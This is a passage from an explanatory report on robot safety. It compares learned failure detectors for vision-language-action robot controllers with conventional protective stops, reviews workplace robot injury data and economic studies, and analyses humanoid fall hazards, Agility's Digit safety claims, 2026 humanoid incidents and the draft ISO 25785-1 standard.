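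Three of the papers compare their detectors directly with SAFE. The table shows results on new tasks or under changed conditions for the better version of each detector. All the scores run from 0 to 1, but the measure differs between rows, so only the two numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Detector and test | Measure | SAFE | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFECAST, real arm, π0 | ROC-AUC over nine alarm settings | 0.26 | 0.38 |
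| SAFECAST, real arm, π0-FAST | ROC-AUC over nine alarm settings | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| FailureSpot, simulation, π0 | ROC-AUC for individual moments | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| FailureSpot, simulation, OpenVLA | ROC-AUC for individual moments | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Hide-and-Seek, real arm, cube tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Hide-and-Seek, real arm, kitchen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate ROC-AUC in a way that gives 0 to a rule that always predicts failure, so a score of 0.5 in their rows does not mean the detector is guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successful runs it does not stop. A balanced accuracy of 0.91 could therefore mean that the detector misses 9% of failures and stops 9% of successful runs.

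SAFE's results also vary widely between papers. For OpenVLA on new LIBERO tasks, Gu and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 73% for the two-layer scorer, while Ma and colleagues measured 55%. Gu and colleagues trained on seven tasks and Ma and colleagues on three, which probably explains part of the gap. A factory that trains a detector on only a few jobs can expect it to do worse on new ones.

### Task failure and danger to people

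These detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, which is a different question from whether it will hurt someone.

| | Nobody in danger | Somebody in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | The worker receives the bracket | The worker receives the bracket, but the arm's elbow hits a colleague on the way |
| Task fails | The bracket falls back into the tray | The bracket falls on the worker's foot |

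A perfect detector of task failure would raise an alarm for both cases in the bottom row and neither in the top row. It would therefore stop the arm for a harmless drop but not for the blow to the colleague.

Calibration can make this worse. If the successful runs include some in which the arm narrowly missed a person, the scores from those runs help set the threshold, and the detector then treats near misses as normal operation.

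The two kinds of failure overlap. Jerky, contradictory movements disrupt the task and alarm anyone nearby, and a slipping bracket is a hazard that a speed limit would not detect. A task-failure detector could therefore prevent some injuries, but nobody has measured how many.

The tests in the five papers involve objects such as cups, blocks, drawers and knives, and none reports how often its detector warned of a collision with a person. The researchers did not use existing simulated tasks that include people, such as those in Human-Robot Gym. A more relevant experiment would put a dummy hand on the bench and label each run by how close the arm came to it, how fast the arm was moving and how hard it pressed. The same kind of scorer could then learn to predict dangerous movements, if the VLA's activations contain the necessary information.

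### What should follow an alarm

Gu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help. For an arm on a bench, stopping is usually the best first response. If the gripper is holding a bracket, the motors should stay on so that the bracket doesn't fall.

Retreating is riskier because the arm has to move again. The VLA should not plan this movement, since the alarm means its plans may be unreliable. A separate program could retrace the arm's recent path, but someone may have stepped into that space, so the safety controller still has to check that the path is clear.

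When a robot asks for help, a person comes closer to a machine that may be malfunctioning. The arm should therefore stop before the robot asks, and the safety controller should keep it still until the person has finished.

Requests for help can also become a nuisance. Suppose the arm attempts 200 handovers per shift and fails at 10% of them, and the detector catches 80% of failures and falsely stops 5% of successful handovers. The worker gets 25 alarms per shift, nine of them false. If developers then improve the VLA so that it fails only 1% of the time, the worker gets about 12 alarms, but roughly six out of seven are false, which gives the worker more reason to ignore them.

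The published experiments mostly evaluate the alarm rather than the response to it. Ma and colleagues leave intervention and recovery to future work, and Seligmann and colleagues propose handing control to a human operator as a next step.

### How an alarm compares with a protective stop

The scorer is fast, but it has to wait for the VLA. Suppose the arm takes a new camera image every 0.5 s and the VLA needs 0.14 s to process it, about as long as one of the models took in Seligmann and colleagues' tests. If someone steps forward just after an image is taken, the detector can take up to 0.64 s to react. Braking takes another 0.3 s, so the arm can take up to 0.94 s to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time. With the safety controller from the earlier example, the arm stops within 0.4 s, during which the person covers 0.64 m.

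This assumes that the first image triggers the alarm. The agreement signal in VLA-FAIL gives 90% of the weight to its previous value at each update, so after a sudden change it takes seven updates to get halfway to the new level, or 3.5 s at two updates per second. The distance signal doesn't have this delay.

An alarm that predicts a failure well in advance can work better than any scanner, because the arm may stop before it does anything wrong. But engineers calculate the separation distance from the longest time a stop can take, and a stop that depends on a failure detector has no maximum time, because the detector may never raise the alarm.

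The detector can also share the VLA's blind spots. If glare hides a person from the VLA, its activations may look like those for an empty bench, and the detector would then miss the person too. A laser scanner doesn't use those activations, so it can still stop the arm.

The detectors' error rates are also far higher than those of protective functions. If a VLA made a dangerous movement once every 1,000 hours and a detector caught 91% of them in time, one would still get through about every 11,000 hours. A protective function at PL d has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. The 91% figure is generous, because the published figures are for task failures, not dangerous movements.

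Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector provides no formal safety guarantee and that robots near people cannot rely on it alone. Engineers can still connect a failure detector to the safety controller as an additional trigger for slowing or stopping the robot. As with a learned person detector, they should not let the failure detector raise the arm's speed limit or shrink the scanner's zone.

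## What workplace injury records show

Researchers test failure detectors on dropped cups and failed grasps, but they have to search death records, employers' accident reports and insurance claims to find out how robots injure people at work. Most of these records describe older robots that followed programmed paths, so they are better evidence about fences, stops and maintenance than about learned controllers.

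### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

American injury databases have had no separate category for robots, so researchers search accident descriptions for words such as "robot". *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses a national census of fatal work injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the reports that employers must send to OSHA after severe injuries such as amputations. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses claims to Ohio's state-run insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers.

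| Study | Years | Cases | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 | 64 (75 unclear) |

In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. In 12 of the 17 cases where the description specified the maintenance task, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

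Most of the robots appear to have been traditional industrial machines. A fence protects people only while they stay outside it, and workers go inside to do maintenance. Nobody recorded how many hours people spent on maintenance, so Layne could not calculate how much more dangerous it was than other work. If maintenance made up 5% of the time people spent near these robots, an hour of it would have been about 27 times as deadly as an hour spent near them doing anything else.

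The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of robots per US manufacturing worker rose eightfold over three decades. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell. Layne believes the keyword search missed some deaths, because many descriptions were short and some robots go by other names, such as "manipulator".

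The severe injuries from stationary robots were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while those from mobile robots were mainly leg and foot fractures. Sanders and colleagues conclude that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities, which a scanner at ankle height can't do.

These reports also cover only states where federal OSHA enforces the rules. They leave out Michigan, which has its own agency and tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count.

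Most of the injuries in the Ohio claims were much less serious. About 85% of the claims were "medical-only", meaning the worker needed at most treatment and a week off. The other 15% accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million in costs, and six workers who could never return to any job accounted for about half the total.

### How to read the Ohio figures

The Ohio study is the largest of the three, but several of its figures are easy to misread. Suresh and colleagues classified 75.7% of the claims as "collaborative", meaning that the worker was sharing a task or workspace with a robot, for example in assembly, material handling or welding. The label does not mean that the robot was a modern arm designed for safe contact.

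The reviewers had to infer this from descriptions of one to three sentences. Their data start in 2001, several years before manufacturers began selling force-limited arms in large numbers. Welders filed more of the claims than any other occupation. The 75.7% figure therefore doesn't show that force limits fail, or that these arms are more dangerous than fenced ones.

The figures on cages are even less certain. The robot was in a cage in 14% of claims and outside one in 31%, but the description was unclear on this point in the remaining 55%. The true share of claims with uncaged robots could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 86%.

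In 19% of the claims, the robot had no power when the injury happened, and in another 33% it was unclear from the description whether the power was on. A protective stop can do little about a robot that is already off, although its arm may still sag or drop its load.

About 58% of the injuries came from contact with objects and equipment. In 165 of these claims, the worker struck the object, for example by standing up and hitting their head on a parked robot arm. Another 21% came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. The falls averaged about $21,500 per claim, almost three times the overall average. Limiting the robot's speed or force would have prevented few of these strains and falls.

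Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed. This is plausible, but the study has no reliable count of workers, robots, or hours spent near robots, so it can't show whether the risk fell along with the number of claims. Injury rates across US private industry also roughly halved over those years, for many reasons unrelated to robots.

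Claims in manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but the pandemic closed many factories for weeks that year, which makes the comparison even harder. Still, because factories were installing more robots over the period, claims per robot may have fallen by more than half.

The insurer's records also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Only four of the 1,076 claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities combined, so the study provides almost no evidence about warehouse robots.

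### What went wrong in individual accidents

Accident descriptions can include details that injury totals leave out, such as whether a safeguard was missing or bypassed. In the first recorded US death caused by a robot, in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker and kept running. Nobody found him for 30 minutes. If the arm had stopped on contact, he might still have died, but the stoppage would have alerted someone.

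A later death happened even though the robot had detected an obstruction and stopped. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, describe a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State. In 2015, the forklift detected something in its path, stopped and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe a 45-year-old warehouse coordinator then tried to remove plastic stuck to the raised forks. He was probably bending or kneeling under them, outside the sensors' field. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed operating, and the forks came down and crushed him.

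The obstacle sensor and the automatic restart both worked as designed. The worker had apparently skipped the emergency stop, which the manufacturer required before anyone cleared an obstruction. Under this design, his life depended on remembering to use it when the machine was still and looked safe.

The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks, all of which rely on workers following the rule every time. The forklift would have been safer if it had restarted only after somebody pressed a button away from the forks, or if a sensor had covered the space under them.

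An explanation might also have saved him. The alarm indicated that something was in the way, but not that the forklift would restart once the object was gone. A display could have shown "Restarts automatically when clear. Press emergency stop first." He had time to read this and could have acted on it. The manufacturer already knew the restart rule, so writing the message would not have required research into neural networks.

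Schoonover and colleagues also describe a demolition robot operator who wore the remote control at his waist. While moving the power cable, he bumped the control against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. The robot had carried out a command, and the operator had not put it into emergency stop mode. An explanation of the robot's movement would have come too late to protect him. An enabling device is meant to prevent such accidental commands.

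A South Korean accident more closely resembles the failures people fear from learned controllers. In November 2023, robotic arms at a vegetable-packaging plant grabbed a worker and crushed him against a conveyor belt, as Selko notes in *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries*. Press reports at the time said the robot had apparently mistaken him for a box.

Even if that is right, it doesn't show that a neural network was at fault. A simple sensor that reacts to any object in a certain position could make the same mistake. Whatever the sensor detected, the arms should not have been able to move at full force with a person within reach. Either the plant had no safeguard against this, or the safeguard failed, or somebody had bypassed it or switched it off. We can't tell which from Selko's one-sentence account. A message such as "box detected" could have warned the worker only if he had seen it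 before the arms moved. A log of the sensor's readings would be more useful to investigators.

### Do more robots mean fewer injuries?

Accident records include people hurt by robots, but not people who avoided an injury because a robot lifted heavy loads for them. Economists estimate the overall effect of robots on injuries by comparing injury rates in industries or regions with different numbers of robots.

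*The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) is the main European study. It covers 15 manufacturing industries in 18 countries from 2011 to 2019. The researchers estimate that a 10% increase in robots per worker leads to 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.066% fewer deaths. An industry with 1,000 injuries a year would therefore have about 980 after going from 10 to 11 robots per thousand workers.

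A simple comparison could mislead, because companies may buy robots where the work is most dangerous, or well-run companies may buy both robots and better guards. De Simone and colleagues address this with an instrumental variable, something that affects how many robots an industry buys but should affect its injuries only through those purchases.

Filomena and Principe (2025), in *Robot adoption and occupational health*, used robot adoption in Japan and South Korea as such a variable to study Italy from 2008 to 2018. If Korean carmakers buy more robots because the technology has improved, Italian carmakers probably will too, but the Korean purchases shouldn't directly affect accidents in Italy. Filomena and Principe also found fewer fatal and non-fatal accidents, particularly among men. The method fails if something else, such as better machine guards, reaches the same industries around the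 world at the same time.

Results varied widely around the European average. ITIF, a US technology think tank, reports that in high-tech industries the same 10% increase was associated with 9.98% fewer injuries. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (2025) reports finding no benefit in low-tech industries, where a large share of accidents happen, or in countries with weak unions and worker protections. The researchers suggest that companies competing mainly on cost may use robots to speed up work and spend less on training.

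The size of the effect is also uncertain. Reljic later gave different figures in *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, an article published by the robot industry's international federation, IFR. The article links "the increase in robot adoption" to a fall of about 4.3% in the death rate and 3.2% in the injury rate. It doesn't specify how large that increase was, so readers can't convert one set of figures into the other. Unlike the earlier figures, these show a larger effect on deaths than on injuries.

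The researchers say they accounted for changes in employment and in the mix of occupations, and they cite a recent meta-analysis that found robots have little effect on total employment. They offer this in reply to the objection that robots might replace workers or move the risk to other people. It is a good answer to the claim that injuries fell only because there were fewer people to injure.

This answer is weaker if the risk moves to workers whose injuries are recorded under another industry. In Ohio, 98 claims came from temporary-agency workers placed in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues had to count these claims under services because the agency was the employer. If European statistics treat agency workers the same way, a factory could give them its most dangerous robot work and appear safer.

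Ang and colleagues compared 33 American states and estimate that a 10% increase in exposure to robots lowers the rate of non-fatal injuries by 0.9% but raises the rate of fatal ones by 1.3%. For 1996 to 2010, this amounts to about 33,000 fewer non-fatal injuries and 42 more deaths a year.

Robots can't have struck most of these additional victims. Layne found only 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years, or fewer than two a year, so the keyword search would have had to miss about 96% of them. One possible explanation is that robots take over routine tasks and leave people with more dangerous ones. Ang and colleagues did find an effect on deaths involving tools and equipment, a category that includes ladders. Alternatively, the comparison between states may have picked up some other change in the same places. Either way, these deaths are not evidence that protective stops failed.

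### Warehouse robots and the pace of work

In many warehouses, robots bring shelves of goods to workers, who pick out the items. This spares workers long walks and some heavy lifting, but the robots can bring the next item sooner than a worker could have walked to it.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared robotic and conventional Amazon warehouses using annual injury records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that the researchers counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work. Typical severe injuries were broken bones and bad falls, while non-severe ones included sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems.

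Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on the original mix of severe and non-severe injuries. Suppose a conventional warehouse has 50 of each per year. Applying the study's percentages would give 30 severe and about 88 non-severe injuries, for a total of about 118 instead of 100. The total rises whenever non-severe injuries make up more than about a third of the original number.

Whether an injury counts as severe also depends on management. A sprained wrist is severe if the worker stays at home, but non-severe if the worker moves to light duties. If robotic warehouses offered light duties more readily, some of the improvement in severe injuries would be due to reclassification, but this would not explain a rise in total injuries.

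Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to more intense work. The increase was especially sharp during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting but reported much higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many items per hour. Some said the work was so repetitive that they burned out or "zoned out".

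Fail-safes do not prevent this kind of harm. Repeated picking can wear out a worker's shoulder even if a scanner keeps every robot away. Better safety functions could make the problem worse. If a new safety filter let the handover arm deliver 300 brackets per shift instead of 200, with no more risk of a collision, the worker would have to screw on 50% more brackets. Neither the arm's force limit nor its protective stop responds to the worker's fatigue.

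Explanations would probably not help much either, since a worker who knows why the next bracket is coming still has to fit it. Employers can instead set lower targets, rotate tasks or let workers control the robot's pace. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* argues that workers should help from the beginning to design how robots fit into their jobs. The European results are consistent with this. In Reljic's later account, injuries and deaths fell where works councils had a right to share in decisions, but not where employers only had to consult them.

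### What the records leave out

These records contain almost no information about learned controllers. None of the three American studies classified accidents by the kind of software controlling the robot, and their data end between 2017 and 2022, before researchers had built most of today's VLAs. The economic studies count industrial robots without separating those with learned controllers from the rest.

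The studies also don't compare workplaces where robots give explanations with similar workplaces where they don't. The forklift accident is a reason to think a clear message could prevent some deaths, but it is only one case, and nobody can know whether the worker would have followed the message.

Injury records also leave out incidents in which nobody gets hurt. If a scanner stops a robot arm ten times a day and fails once in ten years, only the failure appears. Researchers who look only at accidents could conclude that the scanner is unreliable even though it has prevented thousands of injuries.

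Better reporting would close some of these gaps. Layne wrote in 2023 that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots, which would reduce the need for keyword searches. CDC's *Robotics and Workplace Safety* describes injuries from newer robots as poorly documented and lists better tracking among the aims of the agency's robotics research centre. Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed accident descriptions, and Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number.

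A model number would help investigators find a faulty series of arms but would not identify a learned controller. The same arm can run a fixed program in one factory and a VLA in another, and the VLA may change every month. A useful report would also include the software version, whether the robot was in automatic or manual mode, which safety functions were active, and the last message the worker received. An event recorder could supply most of this if the employer had installed one and investigators could read its data.

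Even with perfect reports, researchers would need data on many injuries to measure the effect of explanations. Suppose half of a large group of similar workplaces introduced explanations, and this reduced injuries there by 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 385 injuries across both groups. Ohio's insurer received an average of 54 robot-related claims a year, so this would take about seven years of claims from the entire state.

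Near misses are more common than injuries, so researchers could get an answer sooner by counting them. A safety controller could log every protective stop in which a hand was within a few centimetres of the gripper. Researchers would still have to show that workplaces with fewer near misses also have fewer injuries. They would need another way to study maintenance, because workers may have temporarily disabled the sensors that would record a near miss.

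## Humanoids, for which stopping can be dangerous

Humanoids entered workplaces too recently to appear in these injury records. Manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal, in the report that Mint carried, that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. That is only mildly reassuring, because few humanoids are in use and companies typically keep them apart from workers.

Cutting the power, the most basic fail-safe, is also less safe with a humanoid. When the handover arm loses power, it may drop a bracket or leave a hand trapped, but it won't fall because it is bolted to the bench. A humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Journal.

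### Why a humanoid falls without power

A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance with its ankles, hips and feet. ISO calls this "actively controlled stability" in the draft of its first safety standard for such robots. A four-wheeled cart, by contrast, stays upright with its motors off because its weight always rests over its wheels.

Walking makes a sudden loss of power worse. A walking robot's weight is often ahead of the foot it is standing on, so it relies on the next step to catch itself. In 2006, Jerry Pratt and colleagues worked out where that step has to land for the robot to come to rest. In their simplest model, the distance ahead of the robot's centre of mass is:

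d = v × √(h / g)

Here v is the forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A robot moving at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 1 m above the floor has to put its foot about 32 cm ahead. If a category 0 stop cuts the power in mid-step, the foot may not reach that point.

Agility Robotics' newest humanoid weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. If it fell like a stiff pole from a lean of 5 degrees, its head would hit the floor after about 1.3 s at about 7.3 m/s. The fall would release about 1,150 joules.

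In the earlier example of an arm bumping a worker's chest, the tissue absorbs only about 1.6 joules by the time the force reaches its limit. The estimated energy of a falling humanoid is about 700 times that. A real humanoid's knees would probably buckle, and a person underneath would absorb only part of the energy, but neither effect is large enough to offset that difference.

A falling robot can also hit people well outside its normal working space. Digit 5 could strike someone 1.8 m away in any direction, or 2.2 m away with its arms raised. Engineers who can't rule out a fall have to add this distance to the gap they keep between the robot and people.

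### Other ways to stop

Engineers have several alternatives to cutting the power immediately. They differ mainly in how much of the robot has to keep working during the emergency.

| Response | What has to keep working | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power immediately | Nothing | The robot falls in whatever direction it is leaning |
| Controlled stop, then cut power | Power, motors and balance controller, until the robot reaches a posture it can hold without power | Any of these may fail before then |
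| Step to recover balance | Power, motors and balance controller | The robot steps onto somebody's foot or trips over a box |
| Sit or kneel | Power, motors and balance controller, until the floor supports the body | The robot tips over on the way down or sits on someone |
| Fold inward | Enough joint control to bend the legs and body, but not balance | The robot still comes down, close to its own feet |
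| Wheeled base | Brakes | The robot can still hit someone, or tip over with a heavy load held high |

A controlled stop is a category 1 stop. An arm completes it when its joints stop moving, but a humanoid that is standing still may fall as soon as the power goes off. Its stop therefore has to end either in a posture that needs no balancing or with the legs locked in a position that keeps the robot's weight over its feet.

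Stepping works well in an empty room, but next to a worker, the place where the robot needs to put its foot may be occupied, and the worker has no reason to expect a sudden step sideways.

Folding inward is meant for a robot that has already lost its balance. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, described to the Journal what the company's 80 kg humanoid does if a knee joint stops responding. The robot first tries to recover its balance, and if that fails, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This should protect somebody 1.5 m away, but not a worker kneeling beside the robot to free a jammed box. Reger was describing his own company's design, and his account includes no test results.

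Some companies avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Yuzhe Qin, a co-founder of Dexmate, told the Journal that his company's robot "will not fall" because the battery and electronics are in its wheeled base. That is a good design, but the promise is too strong. A wheeled robot tips forward if it brakes harder than:

a = g × b / h

b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and h is again the height of the centre of mass. If b is 0.3 m and h is 0.5 m, the limit is about 5.9 m/s². If the robot lifts a heavy box and its centre of mass rises to 1 m, the limit drops to about 2.9 m/s², so an emergency stop that was safe with empty hands could topple it. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the robot's speed when its arms are raised. Some wheeled robots balance on two wheels and, like humanoids, fall without power.

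### Relying on the learned balance controller

The handover arm's safety controller can stop the arm by itself, regardless of the VLA's output. A humanoid's safety controller can command the robot to sit, but other software has to keep the robot balanced as it sits down.

On many humanoids, that software is a learned controller. According to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, Agility used NVIDIA's simulation tools to develop the controller that coordinates Digit's whole body. Agility has not specified whether this controller also lowers the robot to the floor in an emergency. If it does, the fail-safe depends on a learned controller, the kind of software it is supposed to protect people from.

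A high performance level for the safety controller doesn't keep the robot from falling as it sits down. Suppose the command to sit fails to arrive less than once per million hours, which meets PL d, but the robot tips over in one of every 1,000 attempts to sit. If people come near it five times an hour and it tries to sit each time, it falls about once every 200 hours.

A learned balance controller is also most likely to perform poorly in an emergency. The robot may need to stop because the floor is oily, a joint has failed or somebody has pushed it, and its training may not have included that situation. The same problem could therefore trigger the stop and prevent the robot from carrying it out.

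Following the Simplex architecture, engineers could add a simpler, conventional backup controller that sits the robot down. This is harder than for an arm, whose backup controller only has to brake. A humanoid's backup has to be able to take over mid-step, while the robot is carrying a box, and still lower the robot safely.

Engineers can at least test stops deliberately, which is much faster than waiting for rare accidents. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) points out that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks, and recommends interrupting robots at random points to check that they respond as planned. If a humanoid makes 3,000 such stops without falling, engineers can be 95% confident that it falls in fewer than 1 in 1,000 stops. At one stop per minute, this test takes 50 hours. Engineers would need to repeat it on wet floors, on slopes and with different loads.

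### How Agility changed Digit's safety system

The third generation of Agility Robotics' robot Digit had only one safety function, a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*.

Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller. Machines normally stop when their safety signal disappears, since the missing signal could mean that something is wrong. The worst result for a robot arm is usually lost time, but a radio fault could make Digit fall even if nobody had been in danger before.

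The next version had an onboard safety controller that could intervene if the main software made a bad decision. Agility also added a handheld control unit for the customer's staff and a category 1 stop for emergencies and lost connections. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the controller's safety functions meet PL d.

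These changes did not make Digit safe enough to work beside people. Agility acknowledges this and kept every robot it deployed behind physical barriers.

The barriers limit how many robots a customer can use. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complained in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls. Co-founder Jonathan Hurst calls safety the biggest obstacle to adoption (Demaitre, 2026, *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*).

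Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as its first humanoid designed to work near people without barriers. AI software uses several types of sensor to detect people, and an independent safety controller oversees the response. The robot can move around a person, stop or sit down. It also uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do.

Agility didn't state in its announcement how long Digit 5 takes to sit. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to detect someone and sit. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. If the robot might still topple at the end, engineers should add its 2.2 m reach, for a total of 5.4 m.

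*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner. If that corner were 2 m away, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could reach the robot in 1.25 s, which in this example is before it finishes sitting. Digit 5 may therefore have to slow down at corners or rely on cameras mounted around the building.

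Choosing between moving away, stopping and sitting creates another risk because, as with the Cruise taxi, the result depends on whether the software interprets the situation correctly. Sitting down is sensible when someone walks towards the robot, but not when a worker is crouching behind it.

### What outsiders have checked

Agility's chief executive claims in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company has already solved the problem of working safely near people. Public evidence from outside the company is much more limited.

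| Claim or milestone | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Field evaluation by a laboratory that OSHA recognises | An earlier Digit passed at one customer's site |
| Safety functions at PL d on an earlier Digit | Agility's own statement |
| Digit 5 works near people without barriers | Agility's own claim, with early customer access expected in the first half of 2027 |
| NVIDIA's inspection programme for Halos | Agility plans to take part |
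| CE mark for sale in the European Union | Agility expects Digit 5 to carry it |
| Compliance with ISO 25785-1 | Not possible until ISO publishes the standard |

The field evaluation is the strongest item on this list. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* describes it as an on-site check for mechanical hazards, electric shock and hazards from interaction with the robot. The paper says that such evaluations apply only to one site, and it does not name the laboratory. Agility goes too far in calling Digit "regulatory-approved", because OSHA recognises private testing laboratories but does not approve products itself. The evaluation is also not evidence that Digit 5 is safe without barriers, because Agility's deployed robots worked behind them.

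NVIDIA's programme prepares products for outside certification and will check Agility's software, computers and cybersecurity against several standards, according to Humanoid Guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*.

A CE mark on Digit 5 would be Agility's declaration that the robot meets European law. Many machines can carry the mark without an outside check. But Agility expects general sales by the end of 2027, when the Machinery Regulation will already apply. A notified body will therefore have to assess Digit 5 if its person detector counts as "self-evolving".

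### What 65,000 hours can establish

Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, all with Digit 4, but doesn't claim that they were free of dangerous failures. If there were no such failures, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 3/65,000 by the rule of three, or about 4.6 per 100,000 hours.

PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so this bound is about 46 times too high. The robot may well be much safer than the bound, but 65,000 hours are too few to show it. If 150 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would need about 2.7 years to reach 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

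Digit 4's operating hours are also weak evidence about Digit 5. The new model has redesigned legs, carries 40% more and relies on a newly added person detector, and the hours can't show how reliably that detector finds a crouching worker. Digit 4 also worked behind a barrier and had few chances to hit anyone, so a record without injuries could reflect the barrier more than the robot.

Digit's hours of work inside barriers could still provide a lot of evidence about falling, because a robot can fall there too. Agility could publish how often Digit fell, how many emergency stops it made and how many of those stops ended in a fall. Those figures would be more useful to a buyer than the total hours.

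### Incidents in 2026

Several humanoids made news in 2026 by moving in ways that alarmed people or hit them. Most of these incidents happened at shows or in shops, not in factories. In its June report, the Journal mentioned a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. It did not report whether a remote operator, a script or a learned controller was directing either robot.

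In September, a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration, knocking a remote control out of his hand, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), a Romanian report that cites Reuters. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The robot finished with what looked like a bow or a martial-arts pose, which suggests a scripted routine, but the report does not establish how the developer was controlling the robot.

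Adevărul also describes a humanoid in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. After a customer pushed it, the robot approached him and made several movements that resembled kicks, and employees stepped in to stop it. The newspaper warns that the video doesn't prove the robot chose to attack. The movements could have come from its programming, from sensors that reacted to the push, or from a remote operator.

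The three kinds of control can overlap. An operator might press a button that starts a recorded dance, while a learned controller keeps the robot balanced. If a kick in the dance hits a child who has come too close, studying the controller's neural network would probably not explain the kick. Investigators would learn more from a log of the operator's commands.

A fail-safe would help no matter what was controlling the robot. Organisers could keep the audience farther away than the robot can kick or fall, and a safety function could end the dance when somebody comes closer than that. The developer's accident also shows why a handheld remote is a poor emergency stop if the person holding it has to stand within reach of the robot, so a colleague farther away should have a second remote.

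### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit raises similar questions about a humanoid intended for factories and homes. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian company Figure, sued the company in federal court. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he made his most detailed safety complaints. According to the lawsuit, he had warned managers that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a skull, and one malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about 6 mm deep into a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure cut back a safety plan after showing it to investors.

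Figure denies the allegations. It said that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it would discredit his claims in court.

The case is mainly about why Gruendel lost his job. Figure could have dismissed him fairly or unfairly whether or not the robot was safe, so an outside laboratory's measurements of how hard the robot hits a test dummy would be better evidence about the danger than a verdict.

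### ISO 25785-1

ISO 25785-1 will be the first international safety standard for industrial robots that must balance. It covers robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means, including four-legged robots and robots that balance on two wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the trade association A3, said at a conference covered by ZDNet Korea that the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. The experts therefore defined the category by what happens when the robot's power goes off.

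The standard's central difficulty is that it can't simply require a robot to switch off. It has to cover the period between detecting a problem and reaching a posture that needs no balancing. Its requirements also have to work for robots that kneel or fold up, and for designs that don't exist yet.

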